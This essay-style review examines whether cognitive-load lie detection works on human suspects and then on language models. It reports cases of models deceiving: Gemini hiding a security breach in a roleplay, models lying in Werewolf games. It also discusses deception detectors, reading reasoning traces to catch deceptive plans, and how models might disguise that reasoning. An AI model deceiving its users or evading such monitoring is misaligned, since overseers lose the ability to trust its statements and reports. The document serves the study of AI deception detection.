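Better averages would show whether these interviews work, but not whether cognitive load is the reason. The psychologist David Neequaye argues that supporters have never stated the load hypothesis clearly enough for a severe test, one it would probably fail if it were false. For *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022), Neequaye read 24 publications to see how they justified the hypothesis. They reused the same set of reasons, but not systematically, so a critic cannot tell which reason to attack. The reasons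 were also ambiguous, which makes it hard to say what result would count against them.

Neequaye (2023), in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examined seven of these justifications and found that nobody knows how sound each one is. One is that liars have to suppress the truth, which takes extra work that an interviewer can exploit. Suppose an experimenter adds load and a burglar's lie still goes unnoticed. A supporter could say that the burglar had rehearsed, that the task was too easy to overload him, or that it was hard enough to overload honest people too. Any of these might be true, but unless the supporter says beforehand how much rehearsal or load would matter, almost no result can refute the hypothesis. For instance, Verschuere and colleagues found that added load did not widen the gap in response times between liars and truth-tellers, but load could still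 work through some other cue.

With a good measure of cognitive load, an experimenter could check whether the liars were under more load than the truth tellers. But Lahay, Leach and colleagues (2025) say in *(MIS)measuring cognitive load and arousal in deception* that researchers have largely overlooked the basic criteria for judging such measures. So when a technique fails, it is hard to tell whether load does not expose liars or the technique did not impose enough of it.

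Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, tested a more specific prediction. If lying under load uses up a limited capacity, people with better attentional control should be more likely to escape detection. Attentional control was related to how quickly people lied, and response times were related to how accurately others detected the lies. But people with better control were no better at escaping detection, and load was not related to any of the other measures. This weakens the case from individual differences, which had rested on Maldonado's finding about people with less working memory. One study is not enough to reject that case, especially since attentional control and working memory are different.

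### Ten liars among a hundred people

Even if the most favourable figures were correct, the chance that a suspect who fails the interview is lying would also depend on how many of the people interviewed are liars. Suppose that 100 people go through a cognitive interview and ten of them lie. With the 2017 accuracy of 67%, the interviewer will on average catch 6.7 of the ten liars, but will also disbelieve 29.7 of the 90 honest people. Of the about 36 people under suspicion, only 18% are lying.

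The general formula is

share of suspects who are lying = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the share of all interviewees who lie, *h* is the share of liars the interviewer catches, and *f* is the share of honest people the interviewer wrongly disbelieves. Other figures from the dispute give these results for the same 100 people:

| Interview and accuracy | People judged to be lying | Liars among them | Share who are lying |
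|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 57% on truths and 47% on lies | 43 | 4.7 | 11% |
| Cognitive, 67% on both | 36 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Cognitive, 62% on truths and 50% on lies | 39 | 5.0 | 13% |
| Cognitive with informed observers, 76% on both | 29 | 7.6 | 26% |

The last row assumes that informed observers judge truths and lies equally accurately. Even then, about three-quarters of the people they disbelieve are telling the truth.

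A verdict of lying from the standard interview is almost worthless here, because it raises the chance that someone is lying only from 10% to 11%. The same verdict from the cognitive interview nearly doubles the original 10%, which could help an investigator decide whose story to check first. Checking 36 people at random would turn up 3.6 liars on average, while checking the 36 who failed the cognitive interview would turn up almost seven. That saves some time if the check is a phone call to a restaurant, but arresting all 36 would mean jailing about 30 innocent people.

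A person who fails the interview is more likely to be lying when more of the interviewees are liars. If half of a group of police suspects are liars, 67% of those who fail will be lying, which is still far from what a court would need. *Lie Detection: What Works?*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, calls for "the utmost caution" with lie-detection methods because their success rates are well below the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

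Requiring stronger evidence before disbelieving someone would protect honest people but let most liars go. Brennen and Magnussen give an example from Criterion-Based Content Analysis, in which an assessor scores a statement for features that real memories tend to have, such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps. On an optimistic estimate of how well this method separates lies from truth, catching 95% of lies would mean also rejecting 75% of true statements, while rejecting only 1% of true statements would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies. At that 1% rate, an assessor judging the 100 people above would accuse about two, one of them honest, and miss nine of the ten liars.

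Even a difference between liars and truth tellers that is large by the standards of psychology can leave many people misclassified. Suppose both groups' scores on some cue follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, and it classifies only 66% of people correctly. To reach 95%, the averages would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

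### From volunteers to suspects

These calculations assume that real suspects behave like the people in the experiments, mostly students, who are young, fairly well educated and used to answering questions on demand. An honest suspect who is exhausted, has a poor memory or is speaking a second language may give the short, hesitant answers that an informed observer has learned to associate with lying. Unexpected questions also made the interview harder for truth tellers, and Parkhouse and Ormerod worry that an insensitive interviewer might therefore mistake more of them for liars. A few such mistakes matter a great deal when most interviewees are honest. If the interviewer in the example disbelieved 43% of honest people instead of 33%, nine more of them would be suspected, and the share of liars among those suspected would fall from 18% to 15%.

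Nobody in these experiments faces prison, either. The effect of higher stakes is hard to predict, because fear could make a guilty suspect clumsier, make him prepare more thoroughly, or make an innocent suspect sound evasive. Brimbal and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hartwig and Bond, thought motivation was unlikely to have affected their failed replication of reverse-order interviewing. Vrij and Leal object that the earlier work did not measure how motivation affects people in interviews designed to separate liars from truth tellers. If they are right that motivation makes truth tellers easier to recognise, laboratory studies underestimate how well the approach works.

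Countermeasures are more likely to reduce accuracy. Mac Giolla and Luke list them among the important practical issues that lack research, so the pooled figures mostly come from liars who did not know how the interview worked. Walczyk and colleagues point out that people learned to beat the polygraph once information about it spread, and they expect the same to happen with interviews that impose load. The obvious countermeasure is to rehearse the lie. Brennen and Magnussen think a reasonably sophisticated suspect could also learn what trained officers look for.

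Suppose that half of the ten liars have learned enough to pass for honest people, so the interviewer disbelieves them only 33% of the time. The interviewer will now suspect five liars instead of 6.7, along with the same 30 honest people, and only 14% of those suspected will be lying. Some countermeasures require no knowledge of the research. Walczyk and colleagues mention that a suspect told to answer quickly can ask the interviewer to repeat the question. The interviewer can hardly treat that as a sign of guilt, since honest people mishear questions too.

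## The case that a machine deceiver escapes human limits

A suspect who rehearses his story or asks to hear the question again is coping with a limited working memory. The detective has the same limit, so he can test on himself whether a liar would struggle to recount an evening backwards. He can make up a dinner, start from the bus home and see how soon he loses his place. Psychologists rely on the same similarity when they ask student volunteers how hard it was to lie and expect the answers to hold for criminal suspects.

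To overload a suspect, an interviewer needs a capacity small enough to fill and some idea of what will fill it. The interviewer's own mental limits are a poor guide to either when the suspect is a language model whose story sits in its context window. Any method that works by exhausting a limit shared by suspect and interviewer may therefore fail on a model without that limit. The argument does not cover every weakness, because a model that has not seen the evidence is as ignorant of it as a human suspect would be.

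### Believing the lie

Some human liars may escape the limit by believing their own lies. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar has the mental load of keeping the truth and the lie apart, and gives off cues that a listener can exploit. Someone who has come to believe the lie has only one version to keep track of, which removes both the load and the cues. If the listener finds out anyway, the punishment may be milder.

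Self-deception requires one person to be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that this is possible because people can hold one memory or attitude consciously and a different one unconsciously. A job applicant might sincerely recall leading a project that he only helped with, while unconsciously retaining some memory of his actual role.

The theory works best if listeners are good at catching lies, because otherwise liars would gain little by hiding their cues. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers offer no evidence of this and that existing research contradicts it. The 54% average supports Vrij, although it comes from judging strangers, and for most of human history people mainly lied to those who knew them. Van Leeuwen, in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, doubts that self-deception evolved for any purpose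 and explains it as a by-product of other features of the mind. A short commentary, *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), argues that self-deception has a drawback, because people who cannot see their own deceit are likely to lose insight into other people's. This repeats the argument from shared limits, since it assumes that people understand liars partly by knowing what it is like to lie.

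Vrij's other objection matters most for machines. He says that people who believe their own stories are not lying. On that view, self-deception makes people sincerely wrong rather than better liars, so no amount of added cognitive load will expose a lie.

A sentence of instructions can put a language model in a similar position. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in which they told Google's model Gemini, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it was a different model called Qwen. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim without convincing evidence or tricks designed to defeat its instructions. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the plain instruction had changed what the model believed about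 itself, in the practical sense that attributing the new belief to it predicts its behaviour. An interviewer would then be unable to detect the strain of suppressing the truth, because the model would not be suppressing it.

Other false statements are closer to acting. One test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini answered that every document was secure and added stage directions about its rigid posture. When told it could stop roleplaying, it nearly always gave its real identity again. So a model's false statement may be a lie, a changed belief or a performance, and only the lie resembles what the burglar does.

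### The interviewer's own memory

Interviewing draws on working memory as well. The detective has to listen, remember, judge what he hears and think of the next question. In *The effects of cognitive load during an investigative interviewing task*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of these demands on 99 people who had never interviewed a witness. All of them watched a six-and-a-half-minute recording of an eight-year-old girl describing a birthday party. One group only watched. Another had to consider carefully what the girl was saying, and a third had to do that and plan follow-up questions, including their wording and order. After 15 minutes of number puzzles, everyone recalled the girl's account and answered 40 questions about it.

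| Task while watching | Self-rated load (out of 100) | Share of recalled details that were correct | Score on the 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 36 | 95% | 63% |
| Consider carefully | 46 | 92% | 56% |
| Consider carefully and plan questions | 53 | 91% | 49% |

On the 40 questions, where wrong answers counted against people, the group with both extra tasks scored 14 points lower than the group that simply watched. The group that only had to consider carefully showed half that gap. Free recall suffered much less, probably because people could leave out whatever they were unsure of. Hanway and colleagues point out that trained interviewers might cope better, but that a real interview involves more tasks, such as building rapport and following the rules of the training. In a follow-up, *Who said what* (2024), mock interviewers watched five witnesses describe the same crime. Load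 again made them remember less accurately, and they were poor at recalling which witness had said what, with or without load.

Evidence that load harms an interviewer's judgement is less convincing. In *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load* (2025), Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues gave 120 people a recording of someone describing a secret mission, truthfully or falsely. Half watched the video and half only heard the sound, which the researchers expected to be less demanding. The listeners proposed more questions, and more good ones, and judged 61.7% of the speakers correctly, compared with 35% for the viewers. But the two groups remembered equally well and reported the same effort, so load may not explain the difference. The faces in these videos may have been misleading, since the viewers recognised only 20% of the truth tellers and there were only three truthful recordings. Bond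 and DePaulo, with far more data, found 54% accuracy both for sound alone and for sound with pictures.

An interviewer who questions a chatbot by typing has no face to watch, but can reread the answers, take a day to think of the next question and ask a colleague to look for contradictions. The interviewer is at the greatest disadvantage in a live spoken interview, because people tire. After three hours, the interviewer will have forgotten much of the first hour. The model will have more text to process than it had at the start, but it does not tire.

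A human detective may do better to let a second copy of the suspect model ask the questions. The copy would have the same limits as the suspect, whatever they are, so tasks that cause errors in one would be reasonable to try on the other. That would restore the advantage that human detectives have with human suspects, but the detective would have to trust the copy.

### Ten events, last to first

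Suppose the warehouse burglar's cover story has ten events. He left work, caught a bus, withdrew cash, met a friend, sat down, ordered, ate, paid, waited for a bus in the rain and got home. The detective asks him to tell it in reverse.

Assume, to begin with, that the burglar learned the story forwards and can find what came before an event only by running through from the start. To report getting home, he passes through all ten events. To report the wait for the bus he passes through nine, and so on, so the whole account takes

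10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 steps

while telling it forwards takes ten. For a story of *n* events, the backward version takes *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 steps, so a story twice as long, with 20 events, would take 210.

This exaggerates his difficulty, because people break a story into parts. If he divides the evening into three events before the restaurant, five in it and two after it, he searches only within each part, and the total falls to 6 + 15 + 3 = 24 steps. But he has to remember which part he has reached while doing everything else that lying requires, and if he loses his place, he can't look it up.

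A language model that has already told the same story once in forward order has all ten events in its context window, word for word. As it produces each new token, it can draw on any earlier one, so the line about paying the bill is available whether the account needs it third or eighth. The model has to find one event at a time, which takes ten lookups in either direction, and 20 for a story twice as long. The window also contains what the model has said so far, which shows its place in the story. Models make errors with material in long windows, but ten events fill only a few lines.

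A full interrogation would also fit in the context windows of many current models. A suspect who talked without stopping for six hours, at 150 words a minute, would say 54,000 words, or about 72,000 tokens, and many models have windows several times that size. A second task, such as remembering a number plate, would add a few more tokens without pushing anything out.

The model is roughly like a suspect who can read from a full record of his own interview, which would defeat the purpose of asking him to tell the story backwards. If the model can also write a reasoning trace, it is as though the suspect could leave the room before each answer, list the ten events in reverse, check the times and return with a clean copy.

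The detective might do better to ask the model to recount the evening in reverse before it has told the story in order. A model that answers without a reasoning trace would have to say when it got home before it had decided when dinner ended, and then make each earlier event fit the later ones it had already described. A model with a trace can avoid this difficulty by first inventing the story in order, in private.

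### No pause to notice

The police officers who watched the 2008 reverse-order interviews thought the liars looked as though they were thinking hard. A chatbot has no leg movements to observe and makes no speech errors unless it writes them in. More fundamentally, a language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token belongs to a truth or a lie, so it can't spend longer on a difficult word. It can do extra computation only by generating more tokens, and a reasoning trace lets it generate them before the visible answer begins.

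An interviewer might count a model's reasoning tokens. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against a sharp break between people and machines. It proposes that the number of reasoning tokens is a direct counterpart of human cognitive load, on the grounds that both increase when a task is complex and that lying is complex for models as well as people.

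Even if a model writes a longer reasoning trace when it lies, the interviewing method may still fail. Vrij, Fisher and colleagues claimed that lying takes more effort and that adding effort makes liars easier to spot. A longer trace would support the first claim, but the second depends on a capacity that runs out, and a model that writes 800 reasoning tokens instead of 500 need not be any closer to a limit. Similarly, an accountant with plenty of paper does more work on a long calculation than on a short one, but he is no more likely to overload his memory and drop a number. If reasoning tokens do reveal lies, an interviewer should count them during ordinary questions and has no obvious reason to ask for the story backwards.

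Models may also lack the verbal signs of strain that people show. Yui (2026) analysed 882,510 messages from 31,479 games of Werewolf played by eight language models. In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves and have to talk the others out of voting them off. In one game, a werewolf falsely claimed to be the doctor, noted in its private reasoning that it should secure another player's support, and won the vote without a sign of hesitation. Yui reports that the lies lacked the hedging and distancing typical of human liars. The models did have a tell, though. Every model referred to itself more when lying, whereas human liars typically refer to themselves less.

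This is a blog post about a game in which lying is part of the rules, and the tell may come partly from the game, since a werewolf's usual lie is a claim about itself. It still illustrates why the case that machines escape human limits should be narrow. Models that show no human strain can give themselves away by other means. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan et al., 2023) reports that models which had just lied answered unrelated yes-or-no questions in a distinctive pattern. An interviewer looking for human signs of lying would miss such a pattern or mistake it for a sign of honesty.

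### No lived evening to compare

Reverse-order recall has always involved comparing accounts of invented events with accounts of events people lived through, and Sporer thinks truth tellers' richer memories explain much of the difference between them and liars. A chatbot that claims to have spent Tuesday evening in a restaurant cannot have done so, so there is no honest version of the same account to compare with the lie.

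Researchers can give a model something to be honest about, but this changes the comparison between truth-teller and liar. Suppose the used car's service history, which the model has in its context window, contains ten entries, one of them a collision. Asked to recount the history backwards, a truthful model lists all ten entries from last to first, while a lying model leaves out the collision and lists nine. Both work from the same text, and neither has lived through the events. The liar's only extra task is to skip an entry, and reversing the order doesn't obviously make that harder.

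A model's nearest equivalent to a lived event may be a task it has carried out itself, such as a morning of changes to a company's software. If the log of its actions is still in the context window, an honest model can again give its account by reading. If the log is gone, the model has nothing to remember and should say that it doesn't know, an answer Masip's judges would have counted as evasive. Either way, it lacks the human truth teller's advantage of a rich memory that improves with a second attempt from a new direction.

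This change affects unexpected questions less. If the log shows which file the model opened first, an honest model can look it up, while a model claiming work it never did has to invent an answer. It may invent one easily and still be wrong, like the liar who never saw where the restaurant tables were.

It is also hard to tell what a model believes. Smith and colleagues explain that people usually infer an animal's beliefs from its desires and actions. A dog's owner who knows that the dog wants food and sees it head for the kitchen infers that it believes there is food there. With a language model, nobody is sure what it wants, if anything, and in a plain conversation it takes no actions apart from producing more text. If a man says he never entered a shop, film of him leaving it shows that his statement is false, but when a model gives two contradictory answers, there is no separate action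 to show which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, such as those that write and run software, because their actions could contradict their words.

One substitute is to ask the same question in a setting where the model has no reason to lie. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a test on its research blog. The researchers first ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief. They then ask it again under pressure, for example with a threat, and if the answers conflict, another model assesses whether the second is a lie. A detective can't do this with a suspect, who would remember the first interview, but a model starts a fresh conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the comparison as often as they like.

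The weak point is the assumption that the model's belief stays the same in both conversations. The Qwen experiment suggests that it may not, because the instruction seemed to change the belief itself. When the question is harmless, researchers can check the belief by rephrasing the question several times within one conversation. But if the model is keeping up a lie in that conversation, they can't trust its answers there and have to infer its belief from what it says elsewhere.

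### What a detector has to detect

Smith and colleagues argue that a lie detector can work on a model only if something reliably accompanies deception, so that a detector developed on known lies also works on new ones. In an earlier essay, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith argue that building a detector is difficult because "deceptive" describes what a whole system is doing, while researchers who look inside a model find small pieces of computation, and someone has to show how the two correspond.

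Smith and colleagues use the example of human interrogation, which they say works, to the extent that it does, because people are more likely to feel stress when they lie. An interrogator can measure or exploit that stress, although a person can lie without it. This account of interviewing is outdated, since the best-supported method, the strategic use of evidence, does not need stress. But the argument applies equally well to cognitive load. Load accompanies many human lies because of how human memory works, but lying does not inherently require it.

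Smith and colleagues' extreme case is a model that consists of a giant lookup table, with a stored reply for every possible question. Some of the replies would be lies by any outside standard. But the model would produce lies and truths in the same way, by fetching an entry, so lying would take no extra effort and leave no internal sign to find. Nobody could build such a table. Smith and colleagues note that storing every possible output of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Still, the example proves that a system can give deceptive answers without any mechanism that marks them as deceptive.

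An interrogator who knows the right answer could still catch the lookup table out. Smith and colleagues hardly count this as detecting deception, because it relies on the checker's knowledge, but that is no drawback for a detective. A detective who withholds the fingerprint report until the thief has denied touching the briefcase also relies on such knowledge, and the method would work as well on a lookup table as on a thief.

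Smith and colleagues expect simple lies to have no common mechanism. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead, with no plan to mislead anyone. In the models of 2025, elaborate deception required a fairly complicated plan, which they struggled to carry out without long written reasoning. They usually stated their intention to deceive in that reasoning, so reading it was a workable way to detect the deception.

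Smith and colleagues doubt that this rule will last. Models are becoming able to do more computation without writing anything down, they might learn to disguise their written reasoning, and developers may build models that reason in numbers instead of words. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence for the rule is partly circular, because researchers who recognise deceptive plans by reading them will not find unwritten ones. While the rule holds, though, a model escapes the limits of human working memory by writing its reasoning down, as a suspect might in a notebook, and an interviewer who can read that reasoning does not need to ask for the story in reverse order.

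## The case that a machine deceiver has limits of its own

Many language models do badly on memory tests that researchers have adapted from psychology, and a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is in its context window. This weakens the argument that a model escapes human limits because nothing in its context window fades, since that argument holds only if the model can use whatever is there.

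An interviewer might be able to exploit weaknesses of this kind if current models still have them and lying makes them worse. They would not, however, support the theory that liars run out of working memory.

### Reading the right line

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Suppose N is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, R, K. The second T is a match, because the letter two places before it is also T. The second K is not a match, but psychologists call it a lure because there is a K three places before it. People get worse at the task as N grows, and they are most likely to report a false match when they see a lure.

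The task should be easy for a language model, because all the letters stay in its context window. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Each model read a short instruction, three solved sequences and a new sequence of 24 letters. Gong filled in the right answer after each letter so that a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers.

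Gong measured sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between a model's responses to matches and its responses to other letters, in units of their spread. Guessing gives 0. If matches and non-matches are equally common and the model favours neither answer, then

accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The median d′ was 2.57 at N = 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. It fell to 0.91 at N = 4 (68%) and 0.52 at N = 6 (60%). The largest model fell from 4.28 to 1.15, or from 98% to 72%. As with people, the errors were mostly about position. At N = 2, a typical model accepted 79% of the lures that were one place off but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

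Gong then looked inside the models to find where they went wrong. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier parts of a text when it computes what comes next. The errors are better explained by the content of nearby letters leaking into the decision than by attention landing on a neighbour of the right letter. When a model missed a true match, its attention was usually on the right letter. Gong also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell matches from lures. Given one match and one lure at N = 2, a typical model's own responses favoured the match 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but a probe reading the same model was almost always right.

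The most direct evidence came from altering the models. When Gong partly erased the identity of the competing letters inside a model, d′ rose by a median of 0.60, while making attention more selective added only 0.05. With the competing letters' identities partly erased, the largest model did better at N = 3 than it did unaltered at N = 2.

These models had the letter, and even information about its position, but failed to use it. A burglar who loses his place in a backward story has instead run out of room in memory and no longer has the missing event in mind. An interviewer might therefore cause errors in a model by adding material that resembles what it needs. The ten events of the burglar's evening are easy to tell apart, but a story with three bus rides and two visits to a cash machine would contain such lures.

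Gong's models are a poor guide to current ones because they date from between 2019 and 2024, the largest is small by today's standards, and all of them had to answer immediately. A model with a reasoning trace could number the letters.

### Facts that keep changing

When a fact changes in ordinary text, its earlier values become lures. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. To report the latest reading, a model has to ignore the first two. When older items make a newer one harder to recall, psychologists call it proactive interference.

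Wang and Sun gave models long streams of such updates, with 46 categories and between 3 and 400 values for each, and then asked for the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of values doubled:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of values)

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Going from 10 values to 20 therefore costs about as much as going from 100 to 200. The wrong answers were mostly values from earlier in the stream, and accuracy fell even when Wang and Sun kept the total length of the text the same. Models with larger context windows were no more resistant, although models with more parameters were. Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped. People can follow such an instruction, and beyond a certain point more outdated information does them little further harm.

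Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. In this larger group, model size did not predict how well a model resisted this decline, and models that reason before answering did no better than the rest. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 tied for first at recalling the *original* value in each category but ranked 35th at recalling the latest. In comparable tests, people usually have more trouble recalling the original value, because new information displaces old.

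Interference had little effect on Claude 4.5 Opus. Chattaraj and Raj combined accuracy at every level of interference into a score with a maximum of about 188. For the latest values, Claude scored 170 and o1 scored 22. Since one model came so close to the maximum, the limit is probably not inherent in language models.

An interviewer would also find it hard to create enough interference. Forty-six categories with 300 values each make 13,800 entries, and with only three values per category the models were right 94% of the time. A suspect who gave three different times for his dinner would already have contradicted himself. Interference might matter more in a long deception. A model that worked on a company's software for weeks and gave different people different versions of events would have to recall what it had last told each of them.

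### A choice that nobody wrote down

In both tests, the answer is somewhere in the text. A liar also has to remember things he has not said. If the burglar decides before the interview that the friend at dinner was called Peter, he can keep the name in mind for an hour until the detective asks for it. Keeping a fixed choice in mind over several turns without writing it down is called latent state persistence.

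Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a number-guessing game. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and inserted a reply confirming that it had. Then they asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations, they asked the same question about each of the other numbers, and they repeated each question 200 times.

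Suppose that a model really does pick a number, that it picks *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that it answers honestly. It will say yes to "Is it 7?" only when it has picked 7, so it will do so in a share *p₇* of the conversations. Since it always picks exactly one number,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

A model that nearly always picks 7 passes this test as easily as one that picks at random, but there is no reason to expect a model that has not picked a number to pass. For seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1, the sum was exactly 0 because they denied every number every time. Each denial is plausible on its own, since a random guess has only a one in ten chance of being right, but together they rule out all ten numbers.

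Some sums were close to 1, but that does not prove that those models had picked a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with 20, so the sum near 1 looks like a coincidence.

Huang and colleagues also tried a yes-no guessing game, which is closer to an interrogation. The model privately picks an object and answers questions that compare it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. It counts as contradicting itself once none of the 60 objects in the game fits all its answers. GPT-4o did so after about 75 questions on average, and 13.5% of its games reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed hidden choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in almost three-quarters of the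 games when they reminded it of its object at every question and gave it correct rankings of the objects.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The reason for expecting trouble applies to newer models too.

### Hangman with private notes

A chatbot does not go on thinking between messages. Each time the user writes, the system gives the model the conversation so far, and the model computes a reply. Anything the model settled on earlier but did not write down is lost, as is anything in a reasoning trace that the system has since discarded.

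*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model in this position can't reliably host a game of hangman. Suppose the player knows the second and last letters of a four-letter word, and both CAKE and GAME fit everything the model has said. The player guesses K. The model has to say yes if the word is CAKE and no if it is GAME. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in both, and it can't be right for both words. It has to either reveal the word or store it somewhere private.

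Baldelli and colleagues let four open models host the game for four turns, then copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the word in one branch, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The test is like interviewing two diners separately, except that the diners are copies of one model.

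| What the model could consult | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Without private notes or earlier reasoning, the models nearly always failed. Some denied every candidate, and others confirmed several. Add-on memory systems that store and retrieve material from the conversation did no better, because the word had never appeared there. The private notes in the last row, which the model rewrote as the game went on, typically used fewer than 100 tokens. Keeping all the earlier reasoning used roughly ten times as many.

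Notes help a model only if it uses them well. In a second task, models played a patient with a hidden illness while a program asked about symptoms. With the same kind of notes, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 18%.

Baldelli and colleagues also describe hangman failures in chat products that ran on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. They asked it to choose a five-digit number and to say, for each guess, how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but misplaced. In every game, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number and later contradicted itself, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that did not fit most of its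 answers or said that it had forgotten. Five spoken games, all in Turkish, are a small sample. Scoring guesses is also error-prone, so the lack of a stored number may not explain every mistake.

Occasional lapses add up over a game. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had not chosen a number, and that kept its answers consistent with earlier ones on 95% of turns and ignored them on the rest. It contradicted itself in 12% of games. A host never contradicts itself if at least one number always fits all its answers so far. In the simulations, games with such a host took 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as many as games with an honest host. A model that improvised its alibi but checked each new detail against what it had already said would look like a suspect with a settled story.

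According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers feed earlier reasoning back to the model. A model set up this way can keep a choice secret without latent state persistence, provided it actually writes the choice in its reasoning trace. An interviewer who doesn't know how the system works therefore can't count on the model forgetting.

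A deceiver may also need less hidden memory than a hangman host does. When a model tells a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident, both the lie and the service history it contradicts are in the context window. Without private notes, the model loses only the parts of its story that it hasn't told yet, and has to make them up when someone asks. Researchers who study lying can guard against this kind of forgetting. *Lying to Win* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model has to write its chosen object in a separate field at every turn, so a false answer is less likely to come from forgetting the object.

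### Counting the work that goes into a lie

A model might still have to do more work to lie than to tell the truth, however much it can remember. People answer more slowly when they lie, and the nearest equivalent in a model is a longer reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales and colleagues gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. They told the models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without regard for truth, and to reply with a single letter.

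| Model | Truthful traces compared with lying ones | Truthful traces compared with indifferent ones | Correct answers in the indifferent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10% shorter | 9% shorter | 12% |
| GPT-OSS | 51% shorter | 52% shorter | 76% |
| Qwen | 68% shorter | 75% shorter | 41% |

Qwen used about three times as many tokens to lie as to tell the truth. Gemma's 10% covers only the answers for which it wrote a trace. It skipped the trace for 28% of answers in the truthful role and 6% in the lying role, so the overall difference was larger than 10%. On questions about facts, however, Gemma's truthful and lying traces were about equally long.

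Having to find the right answer and then hold it back may not be what makes the lying traces long, although some traces show a model doing this. In one, GPT-OSS identified D as correct, ruled it out and picked A. But someone with no regard for truth does not need to find the right answer, so Morales and colleagues expected the indifferent role to produce the shortest traces. Instead, its traces were about as long as the lying ones, and longer in Qwen's case.

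The indifferent role was a flawed comparison. Its instructions also told the models to think carefully, which conflicts with not caring about the answer, and the models dwelt on this conflict in some traces. The models also interpreted the role differently from one another. Picking at random would give 25% correct answers. GPT-OSS got 76%, so it mostly told the truth, while Gemma got 12%, so it must often have worked out the right answer and avoided it, as a liar would.

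Other features of the lying role could make its traces longer. A liar has three wrong options to choose from instead of one right one, and some traces include a ranking of the wrong options by how convincing they sounded. The role is also open to interpretation, and one of Qwen's traces includes a debate over whether the instruction to lie applied to its choice of option at all. Developers also train models to be honest, so an instruction to lie creates a conflict that may take extra text to resolve. Qwen's traces sometimes include speculation that the instruction was a test of its safety rules.

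A simple control would help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a model to work out the right option and reply with the next letter, going back to A after D. The model would have to find the truth and replace it, as a liar does, but the instruction would be a harmless code that left no choice among wrong answers. If the resulting traces were as long as the lying ones, replacing the truth would be enough to explain the extra length. If they were as short as the truthful ones, the extra length would have to come from the role, the choice of a lie or the conflict with honesty.

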